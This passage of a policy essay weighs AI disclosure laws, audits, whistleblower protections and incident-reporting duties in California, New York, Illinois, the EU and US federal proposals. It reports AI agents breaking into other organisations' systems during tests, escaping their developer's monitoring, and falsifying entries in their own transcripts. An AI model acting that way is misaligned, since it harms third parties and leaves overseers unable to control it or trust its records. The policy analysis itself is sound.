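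Secrecy was still reasonable because organisations need years to replace their encryption, and publishing the methods would have helped attackers in the meantime. People could also act on the warning without knowing the details. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several types of encryption, including some that websites commonly use.

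The public will find it harder to judge whether the research should continue. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies argue that slowing down legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Whether they are right depends on how difficult the discoveries were, which the companies are keeping secret.

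The companies could have made their claims easier to check later. Each could have written a full report, sealed it and published its hash on 5 December. Once the vulnerable systems were gone, they could have released the reports, and anyone could have confirmed that nobody had rewritten them. The joint statement included no such commitment. A hash would prove that a company had written its report by 5 December, though not when it made its discoveries.

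### People outside the confidential layers

Layered disclosure favours people whom companies and governments already trust. Even members of Congress had to ask for access. MeriTalk reports that, hours before Anthropic released its papers, two Democratic representatives requested a classified briefing with both companies.

Data workers, patients and welfare claimants are in a weaker position. Hicks observes that the people a system harms have the strongest incentive to find its faults but often can't get evidence such as error logs, which the operator controls. His examples include Horizon, the accounting software at the centre of one of Britain's worst miscarriages of justice. The Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls that the software had reported, and the managers couldn't see the records that would have helped to clear them.

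Affected people could choose a representative to read the material a company keeps confidential. A union, for example, could nominate someone to sign a confidentiality agreement and read the full audit of a developer's labour practices. That person might notice that the auditor had interviewed only workers picked by a contractor.

British courts have a similar arrangement for secret evidence, in which a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence on behalf of someone who can't. After reading it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. A union's nominee would have the same difficulty, so the union's members would have to trust her judgement without hearing her reasons, and she might come to sympathise more with the company than with them. She should at least be free to announce that she disagrees with the public summary, as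 METR can object to Anthropic's cuts without revealing them.

Affected people can also influence a confidential audit without seeing any secrets if they can submit questions before it starts and the auditor has to answer each one in public or explain why not. For example, patients could ask whether anyone had tested a note-taking tool on their dialect, and the auditor could answer without revealing anything about the model's weights.

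Sometimes people need only the information about themselves or their work. A novelist can check a Merkle proof for her own book, and a data worker can compare the developer's record of his pay with what he received. Neither needs security clearance, but the developer has to be willing or legally required to answer them.

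## What turns a finding into a remedy?

A novelist with a Merkle proof can show that her book was in a developer's training data, but the proof doesn't oblige anyone to pay her. METR could report that Anthropic had understated how fast its work was accelerating, but it couldn't order the company to correct its risk report. For a finding to lead to a remedy, five things usually have to be in place:

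- a body with the power to order a change or impose a penalty, and enough staff to use it;
- a deadline for the company to respond;
- a penalty that exceeds the company's gain, allowing for the chance that nobody catches it;
- protection for people who report what they know;
- a way for injured people to get an answer, a correction or compensation.

The EU's rules for online platforms require companies to respond to an auditor by a deadline, but an employer in New York City can publish a very poor impact ratio without having to change anything.

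### What the laws provide

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

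The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrites that state's RAISE Act along the same lines. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and adds a yearly audit. AB 2013, a separate California law, requires a public summary of the data used to train a generative AI system. In Europe, the AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, who can sign a code of practice to show how they comply.

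| | SB 53 | AB 2013 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Fines for developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | No agency named | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission |
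| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | None | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, under another law | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
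| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, under a general EU directive |
| Independent audit | No | No | No | Every year | No yearly audit; outside evaluators under the code |
| Access for researchers | No | No | No | No | Only for evaluators, under the code |
| Affected people | Can report incidents but not sue over them | Can sue over a financial loss, but not for penalties | Can report incidents but not sue | Can report incidents but not sue | No explicit right to sue |

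Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York only require large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, so a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none.

SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. The attorney general can use these provisions to act on an auditor's findings. But a developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and a company that fears penalties can write a vaguer framework. Smaller developers of these models must also report incidents, but neither California nor New York sets a penalty if they don't.

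The state penalties are low for companies of this size. In the earlier deterrence example, a false claim was worth $10 million to a developer. Even if detection were certain, California would have to prove more than ten violations before the penalties exceeded that gain. New York would have to prove five and Illinois four. In Europe, a single fine for a developer with €20 billion in turnover could reach €600 million. Bad publicity may also harm the company in any of these places, but the company can't be sure how much.

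Affected people have little power under the state laws. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. The office can pass reports to the governor, lawmakers and other government bodies. The law doesn't require the office to warn a company attacked by an AI agent.

SB 53 could eventually help outside experts through CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. Of the 14 seats on the board that designs it, three would go to labour organisations and three to groups such as consumer advocates. But the plan depends on money in the state budget, and the board would have no authority over developers.

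### The attack that OpenAI didn't have to report

OpenAI's agents carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July 2026, according to Hugging Face figures in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reports.

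The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

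The first three categories didn't apply because the attack killed or injured no one and did limited financial damage. A developer can therefore have no duty under the third category to report losing control of a model that then breaks into another company.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines SB 53's fourth category one condition at a time. Only this category has an exception for tests, and it covers only tests designed to produce the deception, although Mission Local describes the whole law as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. The exception probably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned for its agents to attack a real company.

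In July, it was harder to tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They may simply have used every available means to complete the task, and nobody had yet reported whether they tried to hide what they did. The evidence of deception became stronger on 26 August, when investigators from METR and Redwood reported falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts. The state official had given his view 16 days earlier.

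Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition the hardest to meet. The ability to hack a company makes agents more dangerous, but this attack fell far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property. Arguably, the condition was still met, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision. All three state laws use the same four categories, so New York and Illinois would have faced the same uncertainty.

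The definition also awkwardly puts investigation before reporting. A developer has no duty to tell the state until it knows enough to say that its model probably deceived it, and learning that may take a thorough investigation.

A report under SB 53 would not have contained much anyway. It needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI took a week to notice the breach. The report would also have been exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish anonymised yearly summaries that combine the reports, but with only a few developers, it could struggle to hide which one had an incident.

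After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reported that Meta had disclosed similar behaviour and that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. It also reported that SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

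California's attorney general announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI in November. But the public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and then learned from OpenAI that it was involved. If a victim doesn't notice an attack and the company behind it chooses to stay silent, the attorney general might never find out.

### A better duty to report

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report stolen weights, a loss of control, and events that reveal unexpected abilities or a failure of safeguards, even if nobody had suffered harm. This would produce more false alarms, but a short notice takes little work, and the developer could send a fuller account once it had contained the problem. Regulators would need the power to update the list of reportable events and to demand evidence, such as how the agents escaped and whether earlier warnings were ignored.

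They also warn against tying the reporting duty to risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for those assessments. If a company must report only the dangers it finds in its own assessment, it has a reason to look less carefully.

OpenAI asked California for stricter rules in August, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. It wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still being trained or tested, as well as stronger cybersecurity. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who said the extra costs could shield OpenAI from smaller rivals but that the protections might still be necessary.

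SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which weakens Kimura's objection. The objection would matter more if lawmakers lowered that threshold. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a start-up would find such costs harder to bear.

### What developers published about their data

Shen and colleagues trace how lawmakers weakened AB 2013 after industry groups objected that the bill was vague and threatened trade secrets. Lawmakers replaced a required "description" of the training data with a "high-level summary" and allowed ranges in place of exact numbers. Supporters had wanted the information to help people choose products and to help workers whose employers use AI to judge them.

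By January 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each posted a document about their training data. OpenAI's was short and listed broad types of sources, such as public, partner and user data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every item in the law. Shen and colleagues found none of the three specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

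xAI instead sued in federal court to block the law. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in breach of the First. It also complained that the law doesn't make clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues make a similar criticism, although they would answer it with more useful disclosures and xAI wants none of the required ones.

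A vague summary may satisfy AB 2013, since the law sets no format to measure it against. If a developer published nothing and a court counted that as one violation, the penalty would be at most $2,500. Private plaintiffs could ask only for an order to comply or for their money back.

California has enforced a comparable duty more actively where an agency is responsible for it. Its privacy agency has taken action against data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for failing to register and pay a yearly fee. New York's RAISE Act is closer to this model. Large developers must file a statement with the new office, renew it every two years and share the office's running costs. The office will at least know which companies it supervises, unlike New York City's department, which keeps no register of audits.

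The European template for data summaries dates from July 2025, and the Commission can now fine developers that ignore it.

### Employees who speak

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

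The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both sides could be describing the same conduct. A conversation with an evaluator about an unreleased model might break a confidentiality policy and also give the evaluator needed information. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the researchers disclosed more than their work required, or whether OpenAI would have punished a more flattering disclosure.

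SB 53 protects employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The protection covers what they tell

- the state's attorney general or a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over them;
- a colleague of the same kind who has authority to investigate or correct the problem.

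METR is not on this list. This section would protect a researcher who took a warning to the attorney general, but not one who gave the same warning only to an outside evaluator. It doesn't protect the evaluators either, because they aren't the developer's employees. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other staff who report violations.

The protection is fairly strong for those it covers. An employee who sues has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and, if the company loses, can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

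Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates and share the concerns with directors every quarter. Illinois has the same three duties. California's SB 53 already contains them, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois duties as an advance on California's law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

A simple amendment could add independent auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement to the protected list. Employees could then speak to them without first judging whether a danger was serious enough to report to the attorney general. The amendment would also weaken OpenAI's control over interviews with Apollo's team, since the company could not punish employees for protected conversations it hadn't arranged.

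### What the federal government has done

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Semafor reports that in early November, officials told a few technology companies at a briefing that they would not publish the framework. Companies that did not attend may hesitate to volunteer for a review whose terms they can't read. The public can't check whether the terms are strict or whether officials apply them equally.

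According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. No state law offers a remedy this quick. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". If officials act on secret standards, a developer can't easily prepare for a review or contest the result, and nobody else can tell when officials let a dangerous model through.

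September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the opposite weakness. Companies publicly backed it, but courts cannot enforce it because it is only "morally binding".

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give auditors a role in federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and it was still a proposal in late November. It uses the states' four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from the first and third. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that phrase.

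| Developer | Threshold over the previous three years | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly independent audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

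A developer with a weak framework could pass the yearly audit by doing the little it had promised. The verification organisation would have the harder task of assessing whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about that, since they would have to weigh possible new medicines against a small chance of mass deaths.

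About five companies would fall into the top group. They would choose their own verification organisations, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. But a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license these organisations and could question their independence from the AI industry. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This would give the organisation a strong reason to report the faults it finds in writing.

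Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). At that rate, the penalty for an 11-day violation would exceed the $10 million gain in the earlier example. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the law. But the bill would apparently override state rules on how companies develop these models, so Illinois could lose its audits before the first one takes place.

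### Disclosure first, or audits from the start?

In 2024 California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the disclosure requirements but left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. Newsom's office defends SB 53 as designed to be updated as threats change. Wiener now says that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

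An auditor who visited once a year might also have missed the attack. But OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test, and an auditor who checked that system beforehand could have found the weakness. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that if SB 1047 had passed, California could have started setting up mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

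The best argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody has settled what a good audit is. Goyal and colleagues list the lack of clear standards among the main obstacles to auditing AI. Only a few hundred people worked on testing the most advanced models in January 2026. New York City required bias audits before there was agreement on how to do them, and one auditor tested a hiring tool with random numbers. Disclosure also gives auditors something to check, because they can compare a company's conduct with the promises in the framework it publishes under SB 53.

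However, companies may get used to writing reports that nobody verifies, as happened with American food labels. Under AB 2013, two of the largest developers have already settled on short, general statements. Each year without audits also gives companies more time to organise against them and leaves auditors with less practice. METR and Redwood learned at OpenAI that two days were too few and that they needed to ask how the company had selected its transcripts, which they could not have learned by waiting for a standard.

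Bad audits can also persist for years. Gujarat's audit system began in 1996, but the state did not extend random assignment of auditors to all its factories until 2015. It therefore seems wise to set a date for audits in the first disclosure law, start with the narrow question of whether a company keeps its published promises, and let a regulator tighten the standard as auditors gain experience. Illinois comes close to this by leaving a year between the start of its law and the first audits. The FRONTIER Act would allow less time, requiring both the first framework and the first audit within a year of its passage.

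Comparing Illinois with California and New York after 2028 won't settle the dispute, because the same few companies operate in all three states. If audits in Illinois make them more careful, they will probably be more careful everywhere.
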